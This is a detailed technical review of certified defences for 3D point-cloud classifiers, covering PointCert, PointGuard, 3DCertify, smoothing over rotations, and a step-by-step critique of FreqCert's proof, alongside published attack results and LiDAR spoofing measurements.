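All four networks compute features from each point's neighbourhood, and in a sparse sample the neighbours are much farther away than in training. Plain PointNet treats each point separately, so it may handle sparse samples better, but Ben Jmaa and Chaieb did not test it.

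A vote can still be correct despite many mistakes if they are scattered across classes, but these may not be. On 64 points, PointNet++ had a precision of 61.51% (the share of its answers for each class that were right, averaged over the classes). Precision that far above accuracy suggests that most of the wrong answers fell in a few classes. In PointCert, those classes would compete strongly with the correct one, and all the sub-clouds of a desk might get the same wrong label.

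Training on sparse clouds prevents most of the accuracy loss from having few points. *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reports 91.09% accuracy on ModelNet40 for a network trained on 1,024 points per object. Training on 64 points gave 89.01%, on 32 gave 87.41% and on 16 gave 83.01%. PointCert's figures might be lower because its hash picks points at random, while a purpose-built downsampling method can spread them more evenly.

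Liu and colleagues found that PointGuard benefits from the same kind of training, both for PointNet on ModelNet40 and for DGCNN on ScanNet, a data set of indoor scans.

Certified accuracy depends both on f's accuracy on single sub-clouds and on how its mistakes are distributed across test clouds. Suppose f labels 87% of all sub-clouds correctly. If every test cloud gets 87% correct votes, PointCert certifies all of them at 50 modifications. If f is instead always wrong on 13% of the clouds and always right on the rest, certified accuracy is about 87%.

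Certified accuracy is lowest when as many clouds as possible fall just short of the required lead. A cloud can fall short only if at least 25% of its votes are wrong. With an average of 13% wrong votes per cloud, at most 52% of the clouds can fail, so certified accuracy is at least 48%. Zhang and colleagues' 79% is well above this minimum, but they don't report how often f was right on single sub-clouds.

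### Filling in the missing points

In Scenario III, a customer receives a trained classifier f and cannot retrain it. The customer instead trains a point completion network, C, to predict the whole cloud from a sub-cloud. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which C reconstructs a recognisable car, sofa or bed from at most 32 points.

The customer splits each of its own clouds into m sub-clouds and trains C to recover the whole cloud from each one. This needs no labels. The error measure is the Chamfer distance, which is the sum of the average distance from each point C produces to the nearest true point and the average distance from each true point to the nearest point C produces.

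Suppose the true points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and C outputs only the point at 0. The first average is 0 because that point is correct. The second is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 because C output no points for the rest of the object. Without the second average, C could get a perfect score by copying its input.

A low Chamfer distance does not mean that f will recognise the result. A completed desk may be close to the true one everywhere and still lack the detail that f uses to tell desks from tables. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second term:

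total loss = Chamfer distance + λ × classification loss

The classification loss is small when f assigns a high probability to the correct label of the completed cloud. Training changes C but not f. The classification loss needs labelled clouds, and by default Zhang and colleagues assume that a quarter of the customer's clouds (about 1,230 on ModelNet40) have labels.

Certified accuracy first rose and then fell as λ increased through 0, 0.00005, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05. The default is 0.0005. When λ is too small, the classifier f misclassifies too many of the completed clouds. When it is too large, the completed clouds no longer resemble the real objects.

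Suppose, for example, that both averages in the Chamfer distance are 0.05, so the distance is 0.1. If f gives the correct label a probability of 10%, the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is about 2.3. With λ = 0.05, this adds 0.115 to the total, more than the Chamfer distance itself. With λ = 0.0005, it adds only about 0.001, but this can still matter because many completions are about equally close to the true shape, and the loss is lower for those that f classifies correctly.

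Too much weight on classification makes classification worse, probably because C learns to produce whatever patterns make f classify the labelled training clouds correctly, and these patterns do not carry over to new objects. Keeping C's output close to real shapes limits this.

Labelling a larger share of the clouds also raised certified accuracy, in a comparison of 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%. So did starting from a completion network already trained on eight classes of ShapeNet, a separate collection of 3D models. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for customers with too few clouds to train C from scratch.

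Scenario III came second even though it was the only one that also used the customer's half of the training clouds. Completion cannot add information about the scanned object. It estimates the shape from 25 points, and if C turns a desk into a convincing table, f will classify it as a table with high confidence.

The customer could also use f, which works well on whole clouds, to label all of its unlabelled clouds, then split them into sub-clouds and train a new classifier on those. Zhang and colleagues do not report this option, which amounts to Scenario II without the provider's help. Some of the labels would be wrong, but given how well Scenario II did, this approach might beat completion, and it would need no extra network.

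### When the customer can only send queries

Training C on the classification loss requires knowing how small changes in a completed cloud affect the output of f. This is easy to compute with access to f's parameters, but a customer who can only send clouds to an online service would have to estimate it from queries. Changing each coordinate of 1,000 points separately takes 3,000 queries for one training step on one sub-cloud.

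Zhang and colleagues instead use knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate f. The customer sends its clouds to the service once and records the raw score f gives each class. It divides these scores by a temperature T of 20 and trains the student to reproduce the resulting probabilities. It can then train C using the student in place of f.

Dividing the scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities helps the student learn how f ranks the losing classes. Suppose f gives three classes the scores 8, 4 and 0. Without the division, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, and the student learns little beyond which class won. With a temperature of 20, they are 40%, 33% and 27%, so the student also learns that f scores the second class above the third.

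Certified accuracy was about the same as with full access to f. It also stayed high when f was a PointNet++ or DGCNN and the student was a PointNet. The method requires the service to return scores or probabilities, since a label alone does not show how close the other classes' scores were to the top score.

The customer can also classify clouds with the student instead of f. This avoids 400 queries per cloud, and the customer can ensure that a student running on its own computer is deterministic, which it cannot do for an online service.

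### The hash function and the type of network

Zhang and colleagues compared MD5 with a simpler hash based on the mean of a point's coordinates. The simpler hash divides the first four digits of the mean by m and uses the remainder as the group. For example, the point (0.3, 0.6, 0.1581) has a mean of 0.3527. When m is 400, dividing 3527 by m leaves a remainder of 327, so the point goes into group 327.

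MD5 gave higher certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its groups being closer in size, as their plot of the group sizes shows. Uneven groups lower accuracy because small groups lose more than large ones gain. If half the groups had 16 points and half had 64, the accuracies reported above would average 86.0%. That is lower than the 87.4% for groups of 32 points, even though the uneven groups average 40 points.

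The two hashes also differ in which points they group together, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of size. Points whose coordinates have the same mean lie on a plane, so each group from the simpler hash consists of thin parallel slices through the object, whereas an MD5 group is close to a random sample. Some of the difference may come from f being less accurate on slices.

PointNet and DGCNN gave nearly the same certified accuracy when trained on sub-clouds. DGCNN does better on dense clouds because it uses local neighbourhoods, but a group of 25 points hardly has any. With 20 neighbours per point, a common setting, each point is linked to almost the whole group. The comparison covers only Scenario II, and the choice of network probably matters much more in Scenario I, given DGCNN's 4.62% on 64 points.

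### Why a poor choice cannot make a certificate false

The theorem holds for any deterministic hash function and any deterministic f, so a poor choice of either changes the votes but doesn't invalidate the certificates. For example, an f that labels everything "chair" would give "chair" all 400 votes for every cloud, and each prediction would be certified against at least 199 added points. Certified accuracy, however, would be no higher than the share of chairs in the test set.

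The same is true of a completion network if it is deterministic and processes each sub-cloud independently. An attacker who computes changes through C, as in the attack on DUP-Net, might flip a single sub-cloud's label more easily, but the proof already counts that vote as lost.

If a developer picks the m or λ that scores best on the test clouds, the reported certified accuracy will be slightly too high as a prediction for new clouds, though all the certificates are still correct.

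### Newer classifiers for sparse clouds

Several papers from 2026 propose models that could serve as a stronger base classifier f for PointCert. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have combined any of them with PointCert or measured their certified accuracy.

Ben Jmaa and Chaieb propose LD-PointNet++, which enlarges the neighbourhood around each sampled point so that it still contains enough points when the cloud is sparse. They train it on dense clouds and report accuracy above 90% across different densities. It would suit a provider who wants one network for both whole clouds and sub-clouds, and it might remove much of the gap between Scenarios I and II. The main uncertainty is whether it still works at 25 points, since their benchmark of existing networks goes no lower than 64.

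*A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026) proposes DC-CCNN++ and tests it under reduced density on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. On ModelNet40, PointMLP's accuracy falls from 93.2% to as low as 37.8%, so the test is demanding enough to be relevant to sub-clouds.

*Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* starts from large networks already trained on other 3D data. Before classifying a cloud, it discards the points that most influence the network's features, because these are often outliers. Like DUP-Net's outlier filter, this step would have to come after hashing.

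The rule for how many points to keep would also need to change. It scores how evenly influence is spread across the points, from 0 to 1, and keeps fewer points when the score is higher. At 0.88, it would keep 123 of 1,024 points but only 3 of 25. Most points in a small sub-cloud matter, so the score is likely to be high and f would have almost nothing left to classify.

The paper's results also suggest that a better f can fix errors caused by sparsity more readily than errors caused by missing parts. With the pretrained network ULIP-2, its method misclassified 8.8% of ModelNet40 objects with reduced density, but 44.6% of objects that were partly hidden. Sub-clouds of ModelNet40 objects resemble the reduced-density objects because they are sparse but cover the whole object. Sub-clouds of real scans are often incomplete as well as sparse.

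Sensor noise can also lower accuracy. In *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, the accuracy of a network trained on clean synthetic scans fell 21 percentage points, to 50.56%, when it was tested on noisy ones. A provider whose customers use real scanners would therefore have to train f on sub-clouds with realistic noise and gaps as well as the right number of points.

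## Attack experiments and how many points real attackers can change

Zhang and colleagues also attacked PointCert, PointGuard, randomized smoothing and an undefended classifier, and counted how many test clouds kept their correct label. This empirical accuracy can overstate robustness if the attack is weak. They adapted two published attacks, one that moves or adds points and one that removes them, to classifiers that decide by vote.

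### Searching for points to move or add

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet by minimising a sum of two terms. The first is how far the target class's score falls below the highest other score, or 0 once the target class wins. The second is the distance between the altered cloud and the original, multiplied by a weight. The attack uses the network's parameters to compute which way to move each point to reduce the sum, moves it slightly and repeats.

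To add points, the program copies critical points, meaning those that supply PointNet's maxima. It then moves the copies in the same way and discards any that barely moved. Xiang and colleagues tried to turn each of 250 ModelNet40 objects into nine wrong classes and succeeded in all 2,250 cases. They added an average of 51 or 88 points to clouds of 1,024, depending on how they measured distance.

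The search keeps the new points close to the object but does not minimise their number, so fewer points might have been enough. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) minimises the number by giving each candidate point a switch between 0 and 1 and optimising the switches along with the positions.

These attacks depend heavily on knowing the network. When Xiang and colleagues tried the same altered clouds on a PointNet trained from a different random start, those with moved points or scattered added points fooled it less than 8% of the time. A fair test of an ensemble therefore needs an attack computed for the ensemble itself, not for an undefended PointNet.

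### Removing critical points

Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, attacked classifiers by deleting points. Their program finds the critical points, ranks them and removes them one at a time, keeping a removal only if the network's confidence in the label does not rise. Removing points makes others critical, so the program recomputes the set. Once the label changes, it puts back every point whose removal was unnecessary.

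In clouds of 2,048 points, PointNet typically had 450 to 500 critical points. The table gives its accuracy on 200 ModelNet40 test objects.

| Share of points removed | Removed at random | Removed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 25% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 0% |

Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that their search finds the smallest possible deletion if it tries every order of removing points. That would take too long, so they stopped it after five seconds per object. A longer search might have lowered the numbers in the right-hand column.

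### Attacks on a vote

For additions, Zhang and colleagues add one point at a time. At each step, they split the cloud as the defence does, or draw subsets or noisy copies for the other two methods. They then search, with no limit on the coordinates, for the position where the new point most raises the base classifier's average error on these smaller clouds. For deletions, they run Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack on each smaller cloud, count how often it picks each point, and delete the points picked most often. For modifications and mixtures, they delete t points and then add t.

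Adding or modifying 1 of 10,000 points cut the undefended model's accuracy substantially. This result appears as a curve, without an exact figure. One point can have such an effect if it lies far from the object. Xiang and colleagues penalised distance from the object, so they used many more points.

PointCert had higher empirical accuracy than PointGuard and randomized smoothing under additions, modifications and mixtures, consistent with its higher certified accuracy. However, the adapted attacks do not seem to exploit PointCert's greatest weakness. As described, the addition attack looks for a point that would do harm in an average sub-cloud, but PointCert's hash assigns each point to only one sub-cloud. Gradient descent cannot control the hash, so the added points end up in more or less random sub-clouds.

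In the earlier example, the winner has 260 votes, its rival has 90 and other labels have 50. An attacker who aims each point at a different group that voted for the winner might succeed with 85 points. If the points land at random, the attacker would need about 142, even if every altered sub-cloud switched to the rival. More are needed because some points share a group and others fall into groups that already vote for the rival.

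The deletion attack has a similar problem. It ranks points by a count that reflects their importance in PointGuard, where each point belongs to many subsets. In PointCert, each point belongs to only one sub-cloud, so the count is 0 or 1 and the ranking cannot distinguish between critical points. A stronger attack would first delete points from the sub-clouds whose votes are easiest to change. PointCert's measured accuracy under both attacks may therefore be well above its worst case.

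### Why PointGuard did better after thousands of deletions

PointGuard kept a higher empirical accuracy than PointCert under the deletion attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how small the clouds become after thousands of points are deleted. PointCert always divides a cloud into 400 groups, so each group shrinks as points are deleted, while PointGuard samples the same number of points however many remain.

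| Points deleted from 10,000 | Average PointCert sub-cloud | PointGuard subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 points | 256 points |
| 5,000 | 12.5 points | 256 points |
| 8,000 | 5 points | 256 points |
| 9,000 | 2.5 points | 256 points |

This does not contradict the proof, because PointCert with 400 groups certifies at most 200 deletions. PointGuard certifies at most 227 in this setting. After thousands of deletions, both methods have a certified accuracy of 0, which is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show which method is better.

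At smaller attack sizes, the ranking under real attacks could also be the reverse of the certified ranking. PointCert certifies 79% of ModelNet40 clouds against 100 deletions, which requires a lead of about half the votes. PointGuard with k = 256 requires a lead of about 93%, which must lower its certified accuracy. But that requirement assumes a worst-case base classifier, and a real PointNet's predictions may barely change when it is given 256 of the remaining 9,900 points.

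Choosing the number of groups from the size of the cloud, so that each group always had about 25 points, would invalidate the certificate. If deleting one point changed the number of groups from 400 to 399, nearly every point would have a new remainder and move to another group. Training the base classifier on sub-clouds of many different sizes is safe and would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

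### Weak attacks and loose certificates

When certified accuracy is far below empirical accuracy, either the attack was weak or the certificate is loose, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

Deletion experiments show how weak attacks can make a classifier look robust. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) removed 200 of 1,024 points from ModelNet40 clouds in three ways. PointNet's accuracy was 87.7% when they chose the points at random, 58.1% with their best method based on critical points, and 44.3% when they chose the points by how much the error would grow if each moved to the centre of the cloud. PointNet's worst-case accuracy was the same in all three tests, so the gap of 43 percentage points between the first and last results came from how the points were chosen.

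Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both attribute the high accuracies they measured under deletion to weak attacks. Liu and colleagues infer this because an undefended classifier sometimes scored above PointGuard's certified accuracy, but a loose certificate would produce the same result. Deletion may also be a weaker kind of attack than addition, in which case PointCert's certificate, which is the same for both, is looser for deletion.

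In their comparison with DUP-Net, Liu and colleagues quote empirical accuracies that Zhou and colleagues, who designed DUP-Net, reported for its upsampling network alone, without the outlier filter. The full defence did worse, because the filter removes more points from a cloud that has already lost some.

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified | Upsampling alone, empirical | Full DUP-Net, empirical | Undefended PointNet, empirical |
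|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% | 73.9% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 64.3% | 63.2% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% |

With the full DUP-Net, the gap is less than one percentage point at every attack size, compared with 2.7 to 4.2 points for upsampling alone. At 100 and 150 deletions, PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy is higher than an undefended PointNet's accuracy against a single attack. If the settings matched, this would prove PointGuard more robust than that PointNet, because a lower bound on PointGuard's worst-case accuracy would exceed an upper bound on PointNet's.

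Zhou and colleagues tested DUP-Net on clouds of 1,024 points, and Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on clouds of 2,048, so 50 deletions from the smaller clouds remove the same share, 4.9%, as 100 from the larger ones. At that share, PointGuard's certified accuracy is 64.3%, and DUP-Net's accuracy under attack was 73.9%. Part of this gap of 9.6 percentage points may be due to a weak attack, since the attacker computed the deletions for plain PointNet and did not know about the defence. Part may be due to PointGuard's certificate, and part to real differences between the classifiers. A cleaner test would run the strongest available attack on PointGuard itself, using the same clouds as the certificate.

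A simple experiment could show how loose PointCert's certificate is under additions. For each sub-cloud, one could search for a single added point that switches its vote to the rival. If the search succeeds for nearly all sub-clouds, an aimed attack needs about as many points as the proof assumes, so the certificate is nearly tight.

### How many points a physical attack can change

A certificate for 100 modified or 200 added points is useful in practice only if attackers cannot change many more. Most published measurements of how many they can change concern LiDAR scanners on vehicles. An attacker can make such a scanner record false points (spoofing) or miss real ones.

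The numbers of points spoofed in early measurements were near the range that PointCert can certify. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) puts the highest number of points its attack could spoof reliably at 60, and notes that better equipment could raise it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports up to 200 stable points on the Velodyne VLP-16, a common scanner with 16 laser beams. On clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert certifies 79% of ModelNet40 objects at 100 additions, so it would cover at least that share at 60. It can cover 200 additions only if all 400 groups agree on the label with the smallest index.

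Later attacks far exceed both ceilings. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a study of attacks on vehicle positioning, cites an injection attack that altered 99% of the points in an 83-degree sector, about 7,000 points, and a removal attack that erased almost all points within 80 degrees. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to inject over 16,000 false points into a VLP-16, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser attack at the same rotation speed. The *PhantomLiDAR* total is more than 80 times the ceiling of 200 and exceeds the number of points in a whole ModelNet40 cloud.

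Jamming can change even more points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes one of the most effective attacks, which affects nearly every laser pulse and leaves a cloud close to random noise.

These counts are for a scan of the surroundings, but PointCert classifies one object cut out of that scan. False points elsewhere in the scene do not count toward the changes the object's certificate allows. But an object inside the affected sector could have nearly all its points altered or erased. A false point that replaces a real one is a modification, so the lower ceiling of 100 applies.

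More groups would not solve this. If a chair and a table have 10,000 points each, with none in common, and a classifier gives them different labels, replacing 5,000 of the chair's points with points from the table produces a cloud 5,000 modifications away from both. That cloud can have only one label, so no classifier can certify both objects against 5,000 modifications. No certificate based on counting modified points can help when an attacker controls 99% of an object's points.

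The maximum number of changes that can be certified is also lower for sparse scans. For a scanned car with 1,000 points in groups of 25, it is 20 additions or 10 modifications, so even the 60 points spoofed in 2019 would be too many.

Density also matters when the attacker places a real object in the scene, because a scanner that records ten times as many points from the target would also record about ten times as many from the added object. Xiang and colleagues simulated small drones hovering near an object by adding model aeroplanes of 64 points each to clouds of 1,024. One aeroplane fooled PointNet in 54.6% of attempts and three in 97.3%. PointCert may be able to handle 64 added points, but in a cloud of 10,000 points, one aeroplane would have about 625.

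Physical attackers are limited by more than the number of points they can change. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, also considers how well an attacker can control the distance, pattern and shape of the false points, and whether the attack works on a moving vehicle. PointCert's proof assumes the attacker fully controls all of these, so thousands of badly placed points may do less harm than the certificate allows for.

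The number of points an attacker can change also depends on the scanner. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an injection attack that requires a known scan pattern and may work less well on newer scanners that randomise the timing of their pulses. If such a scanner limited an attacker to a few dozen false points on a densely scanned object, PointCert's guarantee could cover them. The guarantee can also cover edits to a few points in a stored file, but the file format doesn't prevent someone from editing thousands.

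## Small movements of every point

An attacker who can edit a whole file may prefer to move every point by an amount too small to notice. With 400 groups, PointCert certifies at most 100 modified points, so its guarantee does not cover this attack, however small the movements. It also does not cover a one-degree rotation of the object or ordinary sensor noise, since both change nearly all the coordinates. Other methods guarantee robustness to these changes, some of them deterministically.

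### What a tiny shift does to the groups

MD5 turns the strings "0.5" and "0.50000006" into unrelated numbers. If all 10,000 points shift slightly, each has only about a 1 in 400 chance of staying in its group, and those that stay still have new coordinates. Every sub-cloud therefore changes, so the proof can't guarantee that any vote stays the same.

Accidental shifts should rarely change the label. The new groups are random samples of almost the same object, so the vote shares should be about the same. In the earlier example, the winner leads by about 170 of 400 votes, and this lead would vary between random splits with a standard deviation of about 17.

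Deliberate shifts are more dangerous, because an attacker who knows the hash can choose which group each point goes into. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers differ by about 0.00000006. Moving each coordinate by up to ten such steps in either direction gives 9,261 versions of a point, all within about a millionth of a unit of the original. If the program hashes every digit, these versions almost certainly include one for each of the 400 groups. The attacker could then fill each group with points from a single small patch of the surface, or put all 10,000 points in one group and leave the other 399 without a vote. This would take about four million hash computations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. This attack is inferred from how the hash works, and PointCert's published experiments do not include it.

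Rounding the coordinates before hashing, and giving f the rounded cloud, would restore a small deterministic guarantee, because a point then changes only if it crosses a rounding boundary. If the program rounds to the nearest 0.01 and the coordinates are spread evenly, shifts of up to 0.00001 per coordinate can push about 60 of the 10,000 points across a boundary. PointCert can certify that many changed points if the vote gap is large enough. Shifts of up to 0.0001 can push about 600 points across, which is too many for PointCert to certify.

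### Bounding PointNet's output

Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, prove guarantees for PointNet itself, without a vote. Their program, 3DCertify, works in three steps:

1. It computes bounds on where each point can go. For a rotation, these are linear functions of the angle.
2. It passes the bounds through the network layer by layer, replacing each curved function with a straight line above it and another below it.
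3. It checks whether the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score.

If the check succeeds, no permitted movement can change the label, so the guarantee is deterministic. The label may still be safe if the check fails, because the bounds are wider than the range of scores the network can produce.

Max pooling causes much of this looseness. Suppose a layer outputs y, the larger of x₁ and x₂, where x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ lies between 0 and 1. An earlier method used the constant bound y ≤ 1. Lorenz and colleagues compute the smallest convex shape that contains all possible values and obtain y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂. When x₂ is 0, this limits y to 0.25 instead of 1. The computation becomes too slow when there are many inputs, so 3DCertify pools them in groups of up to ten and then pools the results.

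*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* presents MaxLin, which finds such a bound with a simple formula. It takes the input x_i with the highest upper limit u_i. If l_i is that input's lower limit and u_j is the second-highest upper limit, then

y ≤ u_j + (x_i − l_i)(u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i)

unless x_i is certain to be the largest, in which case y = x_i. In the example, the formula also gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂. On image networks, MaxLin was up to five times as fast as 3DCertify, and its certified radii were up to 40% larger, though on one of the 11 networks they were slightly smaller. MaxLin is also deterministic.

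Lorenz and colleagues tested 3DCertify on 100 ModelNet40 objects, allowing every coordinate of every point to move by up to 0.01, or roughly 1% of the object's size. The percentages below are the share of correctly classified objects that were certified.

| Training of PointNet | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |
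| On attacked clouds | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Using bounds on the output | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |

Training with the bounds lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points but makes most predictions certifiable. With 2,048 points, a PointNet trained this way was 77.4% accurate, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of its correct answers, for a certified accuracy of about 73% against an attacker who may move all 2,048 points. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds even one point or moves one by 0.02.

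3DCertify certified 95.7% of correctly classified 64-point clouds for rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction about the vertical axis, by splitting the range into two-degree pieces and certifying each one. Rotations about all three axes require far more pieces, and the share fell to 58.7% at five degrees per axis. Larger clouds are also harder to certify because max pooling has more inputs. Without splitting, the share certified at three degrees about the vertical axis fell from 97.5% for 16 points to 37.1% for 1,024. Lorenz and colleagues also had to leave out PointNet's alignment networks because current methods of this kind cannot compute efficient bounds for them.

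### Smoothing over rotations and deformations

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise to every coordinate, which blurs the object. *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) and *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) instead apply random rotations, twists and other deformations. A random rotation leaves the shape intact, so the classifier f can remain accurate over a wide range of angles.

Suppose a program turns a cloud about the vertical axis by a random angle between −30° and 30°, and f gives the top label 95% of the time and a rival 5%. If an attacker has already turned the object by δ degrees, the range of angles shifts by δ, so new angles replace a share δ/60 of the old ones. At worst, the top label loses that share and the rival gains it, so the top label stays the most frequent as long as 2δ/60 < 0.9, or δ < 27°.

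This works because the angles of successive turns about one axis add up. They don't when the axes differ, since turning an object 10° about one axis and then 10° about another is not the same as turning it 20° about a third. So for general rotations, Chu and colleagues check a dense grid of rotations with ordinary noise on the points, and prove that every other rotation is close enough to one on the grid. They certified 69.2% of 64-point clouds against any rotation of up to 10°.

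Both methods estimate f's label probabilities from samples, so their guarantees are probabilistic, with a confidence level of 99.9%. Pérez and colleagues use 1,000 samples. In return, both methods can certify many more clouds. For twists of up to 20° about the vertical axis, Chu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for 3DCertify. Pérez and colleagues also timed their method and 3DCertify on the same processor, using a PointNet for 64-point clouds and rotations about the vertical axis. 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for a rotation of 1° and 89,000 seconds for 10°, while their method took about 40 seconds for each noise range.

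They also report certifying 100% of correctly classified 1,024-point clouds against rotations of 3°, but this figure overstates the guarantee. For each object, they tried up to 18 noise ranges and kept the largest certificate. Each range defines a different classifier, so the 100% does not describe any single classifier.

A network can also be designed to ignore rotation by using only features that rotation does not change, such as distances between points. Chowdhury and colleagues tested three such networks and found that they withstood rotation best but were among the weakest against random noise in four of five data sets. Such a network would not make PointCert robust to rotation either, because rotation would still change the coordinates that PointCert hashes, and therefore the groups it forms.

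### Certificates for arbitrary small movements

A guarantee for rotations says nothing about points that move independently. Smoothing can cover these movements too, with a limit on their total ℓ2 length across the cloud. Chu and colleagues report such certificates for PointNet on ModelNet40:

| Points per cloud | Certified accuracy at length 0.05 | Certified accuracy at length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
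| 16 | 74.1% | 61.9% |
| 64 | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| 256 | 84.2% | 77.3% |

Pérez and colleagues found average certified lengths of 0.07 to 0.10 for four networks on clouds of 1,024 points.

These lengths are small for a whole cloud. If 256 points move equally with a combined ℓ2 length of 0.1, each one moves by about 0.006. When every point moves, the per-coordinate guarantee from 3DCertify covers combined lengths of up to 0.78 for 2,048 points. But an ℓ2 certificate of 0.1 also covers one point moving by 0.1 while the rest stay still, which the 3DCertify guarantee does not.

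### How FreqCert forms its groups

In November 2025, Zhou and colleagues published FreqCert, which aims to certify robustness to ℓ2 movements with a vote like PointCert's. It groups points by their role in the object's overall shape, on the theory that small movements change this role only gradually.

The program links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, giving shorter links more weight. From these links it computes the graph Fourier transform, which describes the cloud using eigenvectors that each assign one number to every point. These numbers change slowly across the object at low frequencies and differ sharply between neighbours at high frequencies. A point's dominant frequency is the one whose eigenvector has the largest squared value at that point.

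Three points in a row, with equal links between neighbours, have three frequencies. The table shows the squared values.

| Frequency | Left point | Middle point | Right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Highest | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The two end points share a dominant frequency even though they are the farthest apart.

For real clouds, FreqCert keeps the 128 lowest frequencies and divides them into 32 bands of four. For each band, it draws a sub-cloud of 128 points at random, favouring points whose dominant frequency is near the centre of the band. The classifier f labels the 32 sub-clouds, and FreqCert returns the majority label. The sub-clouds overlap, and in a cloud of 1,024 points, each point appears in four of them on average.

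### FreqCert's reported results

Zhou and colleagues report that FreqCert, with DGCNN as f, has some certified accuracy on ModelNet40 for movements of length up to ε = 0.12, with a sharp drop near 0.10. Randomized smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02 in their test. Using sub-clouds of 32 points extended FreqCert's range to about 0.14 but lowered its certified accuracy for small movements. Sub-clouds of 256 points reduced the range to about 0.08.

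The paper is inconsistent about what ε measures. Its definition of robustness lets every point move by ε, but its theorems limit the Euclidean norm of all the movements combined to ε. If 1,024 points each moved by 0.12, that norm would be 3.84, which is 32 times the theorems' limit for ε = 0.12.

The comparison with smoothing is also misleading. Zhou and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 on each coordinate, which moves a typical point by about 0.8 in an object with a radius of 1. Certifying a length of 0.02 at this noise level requires only that f give the same label to about 52% of the noisy copies, so f must have recognised almost none of them. With σ = 0.05, a label that f gives to 98% of the copies is certified up to about 0.10. Chu and colleagues had certified 77.3% of their test clouds at 0.1 three years earlier, on smaller clouds. FreqCert was therefore not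 the first certificate for continuous ℓ2 movements of point clouds, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues believed.

### Errors in FreqCert's proof

The published proof does not establish FreqCert's certificate. The objections here come from checking its text step by step, not from a published critique.

The most serious problem with FreqCert's proof is that it treats a sub-cloud's vote as safe if the sub-cloud still consists of the same points. Those points have moved, so f receives different coordinates and may return a different label. For example, f could label the 32 original sub-clouds "desk" and every other input "table". If every point moved by a tiny amount, all 32 votes would change even though no point had changed groups. PointCert avoids this because its unaffected sub-clouds are identical to the originals. FreqCert would also need a proof that f tolerates the movements, perhaps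 using 3DCertify's bounds.

The proof also does not show that the groups are stable. FreqCert draws points at random, so two runs on the same cloud can produce different groups. A fixed seed would make the draw repeatable only if the weights stayed the same. If one point's dominant frequency changes, its weights in the bands change too, and the same random numbers may then select different points. One point could therefore alter all 32 sub-clouds, but the proof counts only those that contain it.

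The argument that dominant frequencies are stable has several errors. It defines a point's strength at a frequency as the product of an eigenvector and the point's coordinates, which is undefined because the eigenvector has one entry per point in the cloud and the point has only three coordinates. It also keeps the eigenvectors fixed, although moving the points changes the links and therefore the eigenvectors.

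It then assumes a minimum difference between a point's strongest frequency and the next strongest. The four corners of a rectangle, each linked to its two nearest neighbours, are a counterexample. Every eigenvector has a squared value of 1/4 at every corner, so the difference is zero and a tiny movement can change which frequency is strongest.

A later step bounds the effect of moving a point a distance x by 2x + x², which is claimed to be less than x/2 when x is below 1/4. This is false for every positive x, since 2x alone is four times x/2. At x = 0.1, 2x + x² is 0.21 and x/2 is 0.05.

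### Errors in FreqCert's certified radius

The certified radius is

R = (Δλ√K / 8) · √(g₁² + … + g²ₚ₊₁)

where K = 128 is the number of frequencies kept and Δλ is a gap between eigenvalues, the numbers that order the frequencies. The margins g₁, g₂ and so on are sorted from the smallest, and each should show how far a point is from changing groups. The number p is how many points may change groups before the vote is in danger.

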